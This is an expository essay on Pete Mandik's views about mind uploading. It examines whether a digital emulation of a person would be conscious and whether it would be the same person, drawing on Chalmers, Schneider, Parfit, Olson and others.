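# Pete Mandik on whether an uploaded mind would be conscious and would be the same person

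## What uploading is and what Mandik has said about it

Mind uploading is a hypothetical way of moving a human mind from a brain to a computer. A machine would scan the brain in very fine detail, and a computer would then run a model of it that behaves as the original person did. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer, and the first science fiction stories about it date from the mid-1950s. Philosophers later questioned whether the model would have any experiences and whether it would be the same person who was scanned.

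Pete Mandik is a professor of philosophy at William Paterson University in New Jersey. He wrote *Key Terms in Philosophy of Mind* (2010) and the textbook *This Is Philosophy of Mind*. He has discussed uploading in a 2015 paper, a book review, a chapter written with the philosopher Susan Schneider, and a podcast.

The running example in Mandik (2015), *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, is a man called Jones who wants to get to Mars cheaply. A teleporter on Earth scans his body, records how its molecules fit together, and takes the body apart in the process. A radio signal carries the record to Mars, where a receiver builds a matching body out of new molecules. Mandik calls the arrival "Schmones", so as not to assume that it is Jones. Uploading goes one step further and drops the new body. The record of Jones goes into a computer, which simulates him as he was before the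 scan, and the result is a software being called Digital Schmones. (Mandik's Digital Schmones is a simulation of the whole body. The more usual version models only the brain and gives the model a robot body or a virtual one.)

Mandik stipulates that an upload would pass a Turing-style test for being the original person, meaning that nobody could tell the two apart by their talk or other behaviour. Interviewing the upload therefore won't settle whether the original person survived. If Jones was sure he would survive, Digital Schmones will report that he did, whether or not it is true.

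### Kinds of uploading

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes several procedures, and they raise different problems.

In destructive uploading, the scan destroys the brain. Technicians might freeze the brain, record layer by layer where its neurons are and how they connect, and load this data into a computer model. Chalmers says many people expect this form of uploading to come first, and Mandik assumes it in the paper's main argument.

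Non-destructive uploading leaves the original brain alive. For example, Jones gets up from the table while his upload, Digital Schmones, starts running on a computer in the next room. This kind of uploading would require brain imaging similar to today's but fine enough to record the activity of single neurons and synapses. Chalmers saw no sign that such technology was coming soon.

Gradual uploading replaces the brain part by part. A tiny device attaches to one neuron, copies its function, replaces it and moves on to the next, until nothing biological remains. Jones's brain is also gone by the end, but he could be awake and talking throughout.

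Reconstruction can work without a brain scan. A program uses what Jones left behind. Mandik mentions his Twitter timeline and Facebook updates, and Chalmers adds video, writings, genetic material and the testimony of people who knew him. Mandik places this method at the far end of a scale of how much about Jones is kept. A molecular duplicate keeps nearly everything, a simulated body keeps less, a simulated brain keeps less than that, and a model of whole neurons with no finer detail keeps even less. Each step down carries a greater risk of leaving out something Jones needed to survive.

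Nobody can currently upload a human mind. Holistic News reports that Dobromir Rahnev, a psychologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, considers uploading possible in theory but very far off. Schneider and Mandik wrote in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future* that the OpenWorm project had "successfully uploaded a worm" and put it into a Lego robot. But they describe a robot that behaved like a worm, which falls far short of a particular worm continuing to live in a new body.

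### Is it conscious, and is it Jones?

In 2015, Mandik reviewed *Intelligence Unbound*, a collection of essays on uploading and machine minds, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The review divides the central problem into two questions. The first is whether the machine that takes over from the brain would be conscious. The second is whether, if it would, creating it amounts to the survival of the person whose brain the scan destroyed. Mandik thinks neither question is new to philosophy. People have argued for centuries about whether a mechanism could have a mind, and the literature on teleporters already contains most of the arguments about survival.

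If Digital Schmones has no experiences, it is hard to see how Jones could be living on as Digital Schmones, so a "no" to the consciousness question nearly settles the identity question too. But Digital Schmones could be fully conscious and seem to remember Jones's childhood, and still be a new person who came into existence when the program started. This is easiest to see in the non-destructive case, where Jones is still alive and he and Digital Schmones can go on to have different experiences.

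Part of the difficulty is that "the same" has two meanings. Two new coins can be exactly similar, matching in every feature anyone cares to measure, and still be two coins. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing, and it can hold without much similarity. Mandik lost an appendix in early adulthood, and no sensible person thinks that the patient died and someone else woke up. Chalmers illustrates the distinction with an imaginary twin who matches Chalmers molecule for molecule. Chalmers would survive the twin's death, but if Chalmers were killed, the twin's survival would be at most some consolation. Being exactly like Jones, then, isn't enough for being Jones. A person in Jones's position wants to know whether Digital Schmones is his survival continuant, a later being that is Jones himself, still existing. The twin case doesn't rule this out, because the twin never got any memories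 from Chalmers, whereas Digital Schmones got all of its apparent memories from Jones, and on some theories of personal identity that makes the difference.

Whether an upload would be conscious depends largely on whether functionalism is true. Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. Pain, on this view, is roughly the state that bodily damage causes and that leads to wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. A functional duplicate of Jones, a system whose states have all the same causal roles as his, would therefore have a mind like his, even if it were made of silicon. Biological theorists, by contrast, hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Chalmers thinks functionalism is closer to the truth, partly because how neurons produce experience is as much a mystery as how silicon could.

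In his 2015 paper, Mandik carefully avoids taking a side in this dispute. Jones believes that snow is white. Digital Schmones has a state that plays the same role, at some coarse level of description, and leads it to produce the same sentences. Mandik calls that state a quasi-belief. If certain versions of functionalism are correct, a quasi-belief is a belief, but Mandik's argument doesn't depend on them. Even if functionalism is true, it wouldn't settle whether a person survives uploading, since Chalmers's twin is a functional duplicate too.

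### Mandik's view of the debate

Upload optimists think a person could survive uploading, and upload pessimists think not. Mandik lists Chalmers and Mark Walker as optimists, and Massimo Pigliucci, Joseph Corabi and Schneider as pessimists. These groupings are loose. Chalmers leans toward optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload, and is much more comfortable with a gradual one. One pessimist may think that Digital Schmones has no mind, while another may think it has a mind that isn't Jones's. Mandik also notes other disputes, such as whether a person is a mind at all, and whether a mind depends only on the brain or also on the body and its surroundings.

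Mandik joins neither camp. The 2015 paper confesses to a "strong pull toward meta-pessimism", the view that neither the optimists nor the pessimists can win. There is more than one way to be a meta-pessimist. A sceptic might think there is a fact about whether Digital Schmones is Jones but that nobody can discover it. Others think the dispute is about words, or is empty in some other way. Mandik doesn't specify in the paper which of these is behind the pull. (On consciousness, Mandik's qualia quietism, the view that the technical vocabulary of phenomenal consciousness says too little to support a debate, looks closer to the charge of emptiness.)

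Mandik finds the optimists' and pessimists' cases "equally compelling". He thinks the pessimists' strongest point is how much uploading looks like copying, especially when Jones survives the scan or when one scan is used to make several emulations in several robots. The optimists' strongest argument compares a person to a novel, which remains one novel however many copies are printed.

The optimists' and pessimists' cases may not be as evenly matched as Mandik thinks. Corabi and Schneider reject the comparison with a novel because it violates deep intuitions about what persons are. Mandik replies in a footnote that metaphysical intuitions don't deserve much weight without some independent check. But the appearance of mere copying is also hard to distinguish from an intuition. If intuitions count for little, the pessimists seem to lose more than the optimists, so the balance should tip toward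 optimism, a consequence Mandik doesn't discuss.

Mandik says the debate looks like a stalemate to him, given the terms in which people currently argue, but the paper says explicitly that it does not aim to show that it is one. He uses the apparent stalemate to motivate a way around it, which relies on what he calls metaphysical daring, or betting that one survives a drastic change without knowing that one does.

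Mandik was firmer in an interview from the same year, and posted an excerpt on a blog in June 2015. There Mandik says that the debate, like most in metaphysics, is "irresoluble by argumentation", because everyone already agrees about the evidence and it fits either answer, on consciousness as well as on survival. This is the closest Mandik comes to arguing for the stalemate, and the argument is brief. When the evidence fits two answers, philosophers usually ask which is simpler or fits better with their other beliefs, and Mandik gives no reason in the excerpt to think that this must fail here. The paper is more qualified and is probably the better guide to what Mandik would defend.

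In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% of 931 professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives teleportation into new matter, and 31% toward the view that the person dies. The survey did not ask about uploading. We would expect a split like this if the debate were at a stalemate, but also if the question were hard and nobody had answered it yet.

### Where Mandik's views are on record

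The 2015 paper is the most important source on uploading. Mandik wrote it alone and mostly kept personal opinions separate from those of the two camps. Mandik also wrote the review alone, but much of it describes other people's chapters.

Mandik's chapter with Schneider closes the sixth volume of a Routledge history of the philosophy of mind, edited by Amy Kind. The catalogue entry dates the chapter to 2017, but page proofs are stamped April 2018, so the book may have been printed after its official date. The chapter needs more care as a source for Mandik's views because he and Schneider disagree about uploading. In one passage, they jointly write that uploaders at best create copies of themselves, citing Schneider. The next few paragraphs present the comparison with a novel, citing Mandik, and then Schneider's objection to it. Read alone, the passage about copies would suggest that Mandik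 is a pessimist about uploading, which contradicts his 2015 paper. It is safer to credit him only with points that both clearly endorse, such as that they "consider it an *open question*" whether silicon-based beings can be conscious.

Mandik also hosted a podcast, *SpaceTimeMind*, from 2014 to 2022, for much of that time with the philosopher Richard Brown. The episode descriptions in its listing show that uploading came up often. In March 2015 Brown and Mandik discussed whether a person's experience would fade as silicon chips gradually replaced the neurons. In April Mandik talked to Eric Steinhart about computational theories of life after death, and in September Brown and Mandik debated whether an endless life would eventually turn into hell. The descriptions show what the speakers argued about but not what Mandik concluded, and a host may defend a position for the sake of the conversation.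 The 2015 interview that Mandik excerpted on the blog is a better source for Mandik's own views, because Mandik is answering the questions.

Mandik's textbook *This Is Philosophy of Mind* was published in 2013, and a second edition followed in 2022. According to the contents list on BookCurl, the second edition has a chapter on personal identity and life after death, which includes a section on functionalism and the afterlife. Its closing chapter, "Futuristic Directions", includes the heading "Arguing for uploading". Because an introductory textbook sets out arguments that students ought to know, and this one has sections arguing both for and against functionalism, the heading doesn't prove that Mandik had become an optimist about uploading by 2022.

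## Would an upload be conscious?

Mandik has responded to this question in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In his chapter with Schneider, he treats it as open. In papers he wrote alone, he argues that the question as it is usually asked has too little content to be worth answering. Both responses are easier to understand alongside the best-known argument that an upload would be conscious, which comes from Chalmers.

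### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers starts with a perfect upload, a functional duplicate of Jones's brain. For every neuron, and any other cell or smaller part that matters, a piece of software takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs. Artificial eyes and ears feed the upload signals, which pass through counterparts of the optic nerve, the visual cortex and later brain areas. Chalmers explicitly assumes that this duplicate is possible. It would not be if neurons did something that no computer can calculate.

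To work out whether the duplicate would be conscious, Chalmers imagines creating it by gradual uploading. Each device that replaces one of Jones's neurons does exactly what the neuron did, so Jones behaves as he would have without the replacements. If he said he was conscious at the start, he says so at the end. If he is no longer conscious by then, his consciousness either disappeared at a single step or faded over many.

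Sudden loss seems very unlikely. If replacing one component switches consciousness off, we can replace that component in ten smaller stages instead. The loss then either spreads over several stages, which is fading, or happens at one of them, which we can divide again. If the loss stayed sudden however finely we divided the stages, Jones's whole mental life would have to depend on one neuron or a part of one.

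If Jones's experience fades gradually, at some stage he has lost only part of it. Perhaps he still has visual experiences but no auditory ones, or sees only in black and white. Yet he still sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones and praises the sunset, and he doesn't believe that anything has changed. He would be conscious but badly wrong about his own consciousness. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that Jones most likely stays fully conscious throughout, even after his last neuron has been replaced.

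The duplicate's experiences might still differ from Jones's; tomatoes might look to him the way blue things looked to Jones. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues against this possibility too. ("Qualia" is a philosophers' word for the supposed felt qualities of experience.) If the all-neuron Jones sees red and the all-silicon one sees blue, then somewhere in between there are two stages that differ only in a small part of the brain but differ noticeably in experience. If Jones had both versions of that part in his head, with a switch between them, each flip would change his experience of the tomato from red to blue or back. Because the two circuits do the same work, he would notice nothing and would keep describing a red tomato. Chalmers thinks this is too implausible to accept.

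Chalmers concludes that consciousness is an organisational invariant, meaning that systems with the same causal organisation have the same conscious states, whatever their material. Many properties aren't like this, such as wetness, which a simulated rainstorm lacks. But a simulated computer is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is like being a computer in this respect.

Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls the fading qualia argument perhaps the strongest argument for the view that a conscious system needn't be made of any particular material. The argument isn't a proof, because fading and dancing qualia are strange but not contradictory. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't even find the dancing case absurd. If the front of the brain gets exactly the same signals either way, introspection could easily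 miss a real change in experience.

Schwitzgebel has also raised what he calls the "audience problem", which the blogger Stephen Downes summarises. Chalmers wants to persuade people who doubt that silicon can be conscious, but they have no reason to trust what a half-silicon Jones tells them about his experience. This objection looks more serious, because a doubter expects chips that imitate neurons to produce the same reports whether or not the reports are true. Chalmers predicts that few people will still doubt once they have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behave normally. He may well be right, but people would be just as convinced if those friends and relatives were not conscious.

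The description of Mandik and Brown's podcast episode on fading qualia includes the question of whether armchair philosophy can discover laws of nature, a fair question to put to Chalmers. In *Episode 12*, Brown and Mandik (2014) also asked whether a brain simulation could be conscious while nobody was running it. A functionalist would presumably say no, because a program sitting on a disk has no states that are causing anything.

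### The hard problem of AI consciousness

Schneider and Mandik ask whether the processing in a silicon-based superintelligence would "feel a certain way, from the inside". They call this the hard problem of AI consciousness and apply it to uploads too.

Schneider and Mandik ask whether a machine is conscious at all, since they can't take that for granted. Their question differs from Chalmers's hard problem, which is to explain why people are conscious, given that they are. Scientists could explain everything about how the brain processes colour and still not know why any experience comes with it.

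Ned Block's "harder problem of consciousness" is closer to Schneider and Mandik's problem. Block imagines a being whose mental states interact with each other, and with what it perceives and does, in all the ways that common-sense psychology describes. Its insides differ from ours, and Block says that, for all we know, consciousness depends on those insides. Schneider and Mandik reply that their problem also covers machines that think nothing like us. They add that Block's problem arises only for people who deny that consciousness has an armchair definition in terms of function or representation, while theirs can arise for anyone. The first point doesn't help with uploads, since Digital Schmones is very nearly the being Block describes. The second matters more, because Mandik doesn't share Block's assumptions.

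The suspicion that silicon might not be enough for consciousness comes partly from the problem of other minds. We judge that other people are conscious from their behaviour and from their having bodies like ours, but a machine gives us at most the behaviour. Schneider and Mandik don't consider this a good reason to deny consciousness to machines, since a machine could raise the same doubt about creatures made of carbon.

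Schneider and Mandik also appeal to chemistry. Carbon forms stronger and more stable bonds than silicon, and forms double bonds more easily, so it has an extraordinary number of compounds. That is why people who study the possibility of life elsewhere expect it to be carbon-based. If the difference matters this much to life, Schneider and Mandik say, we shouldn't rule out that it matters to consciousness. This is a weak argument. Organisms need versatile molecules to build and repair themselves, whereas a factory builds a computer chip. Nothing in the chemistry suggests that having an experience requires a wide range of compounds. But they use the argument only to show that the matter isn't yet clear, and they say they are not endorsing biological naturalism, the view associated with John Searle that has historically gone with denying that machines can be conscious.

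Schneider and Mandik also say they don't find Searle's most famous argument, the Chinese Room, compelling, and they refer readers to other work for the reasons. Searle imagines sitting in a room and following English instructions for answering messages in Chinese. People outside think he is fluent, but he doesn't understand a word, and he concludes that running a program isn't enough for real intelligence. So Schneider and Mandik's doubt about silicon comes from how little anyone knows, and they offer no argument that a program couldn't be conscious.

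### A test with brain chips

Schneider and Mandik suggest two discoveries that would help. One is a silicon-based species that arose naturally and has its own vocabulary for what experience is like. If these creatures had never had a biological species to imitate, their talk would make it more plausible that silicon can be conscious. Digital Schmones's talk about experience doesn't offer this support, since he got all of it from Jones. Schneider and Mandik admit we are unlikely to find such a species.

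The other is a real version of gradual replacement. Surgeons replace the neurons that support Jones's visual experience with chips. If the chips don't support it, Jones should show signs of this. He might report that he can't see, or he might behave oddly without realising that anything is wrong, like some blind patients who insist that they can see. Schneider and Mandik call this a "substitution failure".

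A single failure might only mean that the engineers had left something out. If they failed for years, we could reasonably start to suspect that silicon itself was the problem. The authors say even this would be only some evidence, not proof, that machines can't be conscious, because the science might still have fallen short. They also allow for the opposite error, since someone might doctor a chip to signal consciousness when there was none.

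Chalmers would say that the test can't work as described, because a chip that does everything the neurons did will lead Jones to say everything he would have said, whatever happens to his experience. Schneider and Mandik reply that they doubt a silicon chip could do this. They would expect a chip that didn't support consciousness to send different signals to other parts of the brain, so it wouldn't be a functional duplicate. Schwitzgebel splits the replacement argument into two premises, that someone could make a functional equivalent of you from a different material and that this equivalent would be conscious. Schneider and Mandik question the first premise and can accept the second.

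Their position is consistent, and it questions something that Chalmers only assumes. But they give little reason to share the doubt. Neurons affect each other through electrical and chemical signals. An engineer who knew those signals well enough could in principle build a device that sends the same ones, unless neurons do something that no computer can calculate or no device can reproduce. Schneider and Mandik don't suggest what that might be. They ask whether the new component wouldn't "somehow signal" a defect in consciousness, but they don't explain how it would.

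Their reply is even harder to apply to Digital Schmones, because Mandik stipulates that he behaves just like Jones. If the program matches Jones neuron by neuron, functional duplication is part of the example. Schneider and Mandik can doubt that anyone will ever build such a program, but if someone does, they can object to the conclusion that it is conscious only by rejecting the principle that function fixes consciousness.

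If instead only the outward behaviour matches, the program might produce the same sentences by a very different route. This case is closer to how Mandik describes Digital Schmones, whose quasi-beliefs play the same roles as Jones's beliefs at some coarse level. Chalmers's argument doesn't cover such a program, so it leaves open whether the program would be conscious. The chip test no longer helps, because it relies on odd reports and behaviour, which the example rules out.

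Destructive uploading also has the practical problem that Jones is never half silicon, so he could never report partway through that the colours had gone. The evidence would have to come from other people with chips in their brains, and it might not apply to a program running on a separate computer.

### Qualia quietism

Writing alone, Mandik came to doubt that we understand the question of whether there is something it is like to be Digital Schmones. Everyone discussed so far has assumed that we do.

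In *Beware of the Unicorn*, Mandik (2009) argues against two popular ways of explaining consciousness. Higher-order theories hold that a person's pain is conscious because they have another mental state, such as a thought, that represents it. First-order theories explain what it is like to see a tomato by the redness that the experience represents. Both types of theory require a property of being represented, and Mandik argues that there is no such property. His argument is that people can think about unicorns, which don't exist. A relation can hold only between things that exist, so thinking about something is not a relation to it, and being thought about is not a property. The same holds for pains and tomatoes, since "thinking about" means the same thing in each case.

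Defenders might reply that experiences, at least, can only represent colours that something could have. Mandik's counterexample is an afterimage. If you stare at a strong blue and then look at something black, you see a yellow exactly as dark as black, which is a colour no object could have.

If Mandik is right, having a program that keeps track of its own states isn't enough to make Digital Schmones conscious, so one easy argument for conscious machines fails. But Mandik ends the 2009 paper by asking how representing might help to explain states that there is something it is like to be in. He still thought that this phrase picked out something to explain, so he was not yet a quietist.

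By 2016 Mandik had given that up. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, Mandik (2016) complains that nobody defines "phenomenal", the technical term in "phenomenal consciousness". Philosophers explain it with "qualitative", "feely" or "what-it's-like", and then explain those words with each other. Pop stars sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love, but Mandik sees little evidence that they mean some peculiar property of their mental states. Believers in phenomenal properties can tell us to look inward and notice properties like *that*, but each of them might be pointing at something different, or at nothing.

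This is the main reason for Mandik's qualia quietism. He responds to the whole debate with "No comment," neither affirming nor denying that qualia exist.

Mandik's view differs from the illusionism of the philosopher Keith Frankish, who holds that experiences seem to have phenomenal properties but don't. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) grants that people have a powerful intuition that phenomenality is real, but recommends not trusting it. Mandik is strongly sympathetic, and says he would side with Frankish if the only alternative were realism. But he thinks an illusionist has to say what the illusion is an illusion *of*, and can't do so with the circle of technical terms.

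Frankish sometimes describes phenomenal properties as "magical" or "anomalous". These terms at least have some content, but if they describe the supposed illusion, Mandik doubts that there is one. A good conjuror can make a ball seem to vanish in front of almost any audience, but when Mandik sees something green, nothing about his experience seems to him to break the laws of nature. He suspects that the people who find experience magical have read a lot of philosophy, and he would call this a strange belief, not an illusion. His main evidence is his own introspection, so a good survey of people who have never studied philosophy could prove him wrong.

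The charge of circularity is also questionable. Most people couldn't give an informative definition of "red" either, and they learned the word from examples. The obvious difference is that people can check each other's use of "red" against the same tomato. But a realist could say that we all know pain when we feel it, and that this is a good enough example.

Mandik still holds the view but now puts it more softly. According to the notes for his interview with Frankish (2022), in *Mind to Mind*, he explains "why 'what it is like' talk is empty". In 2025 he published a "Qualia Quietism Manifesto", which Closer to Truth's *Mandik's Qualia Quietism* quotes at length. There he denies thinking that the word "qualia" is "somehow magically meaning-repellent". He now stresses that philosophers use it for too many different things, and that there are better ways of talking.

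### Can a quietist call the question open?

The joint chapter treats it as an open question whether silicon processing would feel a certain way from the inside. In the 2016 paper, Mandik includes "feely" among the words he finds uninformative. If there is nothing informative to say about whether Jones has phenomenal consciousness, the same is true of Digital Schmones, and it is odd to call a question open if no answer to it would tell us anything.

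Illusionists have an easier time with this question than quietists do. In Hear This Idea's *Keith Frankish on Illusionism about Consciousness*, Frankish considers which parts of the brain make the lights come on. "The lights don't come on," he says, "so it's a silly question." A quietist can't give that answer, because he declines to comment on whether the lights are on or off.

Mandik doesn't explain in either work how the two fit together, so any reconciliation has to be inferred. The simplest explanation is that he accepted wording he wouldn't have chosen himself. The chapter cites Schneider's earlier work when it introduces the hard problem of AI consciousness, and its reference list gives Mandik's chapter on robot pain, whose proofs are dated December 2016, as forthcoming. He may have agreed to the text before he settled on quietism, though the conflict would remain.

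He could also rely on the chapter's claim to be neutral, since Schneider and Mandik say that their problem arises whatever the right analysis of consciousness turns out to be. Perhaps they use "open" to allow that the question may be confused. But they describe it as a hard problem in its own right, which is strange if the question might have no content.

The best reconciliation is to read "conscious" in a more modest sense. Mandik is happy to talk about consciousness and experience in what he calls "weak" and functional ways. For instance, people can usually tell whether they saw or felt that a piece of metal was hot, and he doesn't mind saying that this is a matter of how their experience seemed to them. *Robot Pain* likewise uses ordinary English when it considers robots elaborate enough to "suffer real pain". The 2025 manifesto, as Closer to Truth quotes it, lists questions we could discuss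 instead of qualia, including whether something that sees red must be a biological organism or might be an artifact. This is very close to asking whether Digital Schmones is conscious, in words a quietist can use, and it is the nearest Mandik comes to stating a reconciliation himself.

This reading also suits the chip test, which checks for changes in what Jones can do and report. But it fits badly with the worry, raised in the chapter, that uploads might process information brilliantly and have no inner experience. It also leaves less open than the chapter suggests. If seeing red depends only on what a state does at a coarse level, then Digital Schmones sees red by stipulation. The question is open only if seeing red depends on finer details of how a brain carries out those functions, and Mandik would have to say which details count.

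Closer to Truth calls Mandik's own theory of consciousness "neurofunctionalism" and says that it ties the causal roles specifically to neurons. If only neurons can fill those roles, a computer program wouldn't be conscious. But the same page also credits Mandik with the idea that experiences are conscious because they represent themselves, which he argued against in *Beware of the Unicorn*, so it isn't a reliable guide to whether he now thinks a computer program could be conscious.

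## Would the upload be the same person?

Mandik finds two arguments equally compelling, the pessimists' argument from copying and the optimists' argument from novels. Both are about identity, so they would still need answers even if everyone agreed that Digital Schmones was conscious.

### Why uploading looks like copying

Uploading looks most like copying when Jones survives the scan, or when technicians use one scan to start several emulations. Mandik points out that Jones and the emulations can then be in different places and have different futures, so the procedure seems to have created several people without moving anyone. On this view, he says, "mind cloning" might be a better name for uploading.

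Schneider and Mandik illustrate the problem with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan tries to escape a brain tumour by uploading his mind. The scan copies the contents of his brain precisely, but he wakes up on the operating table, astonished to be in his old body. They give several reasons why he should have expected this. Objects generally follow a continuous path through space, but Jake's brain stays where it is while his consciousness would somehow have to move into a computer and later into an android. The android is made of entirely different matter. Several androids could also run the same upload, and at most one could be Jake, because ordinary objects aren't in several places at once.

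The point about paths is probably Schneider's. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) quotes a 2012 article in which Schneider and Corabi call the person's jump from brain to computer "oddly discontinuous". Mandik doesn't use the point in his paper.

Jake's surprise is weaker evidence than it seems. The upload would also remember lying down for the scan, but it would find itself in a computer or an android and report that the procedure had worked. Someone who thinks that Jake splits in two would expect both Jake's surprise and the upload's report.

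The story also doesn't settle what happens when the scan destroys the brain. Chalmers connects this case to one in which the brain survives. If a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, there is a biological Dave and a digital one. It is natural to say that only the biological one is Dave, and that he keeps Dave's possessions and friends. If the digital one isn't Dave while the brain exists, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave.

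Closest-continuer theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, so the digital Dave is the original person only if the biological Dave is gone. Chalmers notes that some people will find this unacceptable, because it makes a person's survival depend on what happens to somebody else.

### One novel, many copies

Mandik's argument for the optimists starts from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Printers have made thousands of copies, some hardback and some paperback, but they are all copies of one novel. The novel itself is dystopian, but it is neither hardback nor paperback. If people are repeatable in the same way, Jones's brain and all his uploads could be copies of a single Jones, and uploading would be no more impossible than Gibson emailing a manuscript to his publisher.

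To make this plausible, Mandik points out that much of what we think, want and experience is abstract. He borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A man who wants a sloop, a kind of sailing boat, may not want any particular one, just "relief from slooplessness". Mandik's other example is that someone who sees a patch of red on two occasions may have exactly the same experience both times. The philosopher Michael Tye calls the felt character of experience abstract in this sense.

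Neither example shows that a person is repeatable. The man doesn't want any particular boat, but his desire still belongs to one particular man. If his neighbour also wants a sloop, they are still two people. The experience of red can occur many times, but it can also occur in many people. If having exactly similar experiences made two people one person, Chalmers and his imaginary molecule-for-molecule twin would be the same person.

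Mandik concludes cautiously that if what matters for having his mind is abstract in these ways, "the possibility opens" of a deep analogy between a life and a story. A pessimist can accept both examples and reject the condition. The example of red also relies on talk of "what it is like", which Mandik was calling uninformative a year later, so as a quietist he would have to restate the example.

Optimists could exclude the twin by requiring that a copy come from the original in the right way. A book counts as a copy of *Neuromancer* partly because its text comes from Gibson's, and Digital Schmones comes from Jones in a way that the twin doesn't come from Chalmers. Without this requirement, Jones might survive without uploading if someone similar enough existed elsewhere. In SpaceTimeMind's *Episode 4*, Mandik, Brown and Schwitzgebel discussed whether you are "effectively immortal" if there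 are infinitely many situations containing someone intrinsically similar to you. The episode notes don't include Mandik's answer.

Schneider objects that minds can't be abstract objects. Philosophers usually define abstract objects, such as equations, as having no location, no causes or effects, and no history. A program is abstract in this sense. But thoughts cause things and happen somewhere, and we can tell by introspection that time passes for us. So, she says, a mind is at most a running instance of a program, and a running instance is physical. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, makes a similar objection to the idea that a person is a pattern. If you rearrange a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs change position, but the square pattern doesn't become a circular one. People do change, for instance by falling asleep, so they can't be patterns.

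Mandik's footnote about not trusting intuitions doesn't answer the newer objection, which depends on what "abstract" means and on the fact that people think and change. He wrote the footnote in reply to an earlier article, in which Schneider and Corabi appealed only to intuition. Mandik doesn't respond to the newer objection in the joint chapter, where the two authors agree only that these are all "very controversial positions".

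The 2015 paper suggests a response, because Mandik says there that words like "abstract" are "up for grabs" and that stories count as abstract because they can outlast any particular paper and ink. Gibson's novel didn't exist until he wrote it, so it isn't timeless as an equation is supposed to be, but it has thousands of copies. Perhaps people could also have both a history and many copies.

But the comparison still fails once the copies are running. If someone spills coffee on one copy of *Neuromancer*, that copy has a stain and the novel doesn't. By the same reasoning, if only one of Jones's uploads is in pain, the pain belongs to that upload and not to Jones. This can't be right, because Jones is the sort of thing that feels pain. The comparison works much better for a backup in storage than for two uploads leading separate lives.

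Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that optimists need something like Mandik's comparison. A fax machine sends instructions for printing another sheet, not the paper itself. Uploading likewise sends only information, so it can send a person only if the person *is* information. If a manuscript is scanned and then burned, the novel survives, but a painting treated the same way is lost. Goldwater concludes that uploading could preserve a mind only if minds are abstract, like novels, and takes no stand on whether they are. If he and Schneider are both right, nobody can survive by being scanned.

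### Two uploads and one Jones

Many optimists would reject Goldwater's condition. They think a person survives through psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of memory, belief, intention and character, with later states coming from earlier ones. An old man may have forgotten his childhood, but he remembers his forties, and in his forties he remembered being a boy. Digital Schmones's states come from Jones's in much the same way, so if they are real mental states, he seems to be psychologically continuous with Jones.

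The answer depends largely on one's theory of personal identity. In the 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 34% of philosophers favoured a psychological view and 17% a biological one. Among those with a psychological view, 67% thought that a person survives teleportation, compared with 12% of those with a biological view.

The theory has a problem if technicians load Jones's scan into two computers, producing A and B. Both are psychologically continuous with Jones in exactly the same way, so if one of them is Jones, the other is too. But if both are Jones, then A is B, which is false because A might be playing chess while B is asleep. So it seems that neither is Jones. Olson adds that a single upload does to Jones just what a double upload does, so he shouldn't survive a single upload either.

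The usual solution is that continuity preserves a person only when it doesn't branch. Olson finds this arbitrary, because switching on the second computer would then end Jones's life without affecting the first computer. The rule also makes non-destructive uploading fatal, even though Jones gets up from the table unharmed. For all anyone knows, Martians are secretly scanning people and running the copies, and if so, the rule implies that the people scanned stop existing without anyone noticing. Someone could add that the person with the original body takes priority, but then bodily continuity would matter, and optimists had said that Jones could survive without it.

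Derek Parfit thought we should stop worrying about identity. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he preferred to say that the question of which branch is the original person has no answer. In his view, what matters is roughly psychological continuity, which Jones has with both A and B. A double upload would then give Jones what he wanted from survival, even if neither A nor B is Jones.

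Schneider and Mandik mention Parfit only briefly. They say he may be right that "there is no identity to begin with", in which case survival "is not an issue for you". This is misleading, because Parfit thought that something important could still continue. But if he was right that the identity question has no answer, that would support one version of the meta-pessimism Mandik feels drawn to, which holds that the dispute is empty. Mandik doesn't argue this way in his 2015 paper, where he still asks whether Digital Schmones is Jones's survival continuant.

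Olson has a good test of whether psychological continuity is what matters. In it, kidnappers will scan you without harming you and then torture either you or the upload, and you choose which. If psychological continuity were all that mattered, you should be indifferent. Olson would much prefer that they torture the upload, even if he were completely selfish, and most people would probably agree. A follower of Parfit could reply that we have this preference only because we grew up in a world without uploads. Olson admits he isn't very confident about the case.

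The 2022 edition of Mandik's textbook has the heading "The fission problem for the psychological approach" ("fission" means branching), according to the contents list on BookCurl. The next headings cover the bodily approach, the theory that people are made up of temporal parts, and the view that there is no self. So Mandik teaches branching as a problem for psychological theories, but the headings don't show which theory he prefers, if any.

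### Ranking the cases by resemblance

Mandik can compare Jones's options without choosing between these theories. He holds that the more a being differs from Jones, the more daring it is to regard that being as Jones. So the teleported Schmones, who has the same kinds of particles in the same arrangement, is the safest to regard as Jones. The emulations of Jones's body and brain come next, and a reconstruction from his records is the riskiest.

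Mandik also gives estimates of how much information the different bets would require. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human body contains 10⁴⁵ bits at the finest grain physics allows, and that a brain contains 10¹⁵ bits at a coarser grain. Martine Rothblatt thinks that one terabyte (about 8 × 10¹² bits), which fits on an ordinary hard drive, would hold a person's mannerisms, personality, memories and beliefs.

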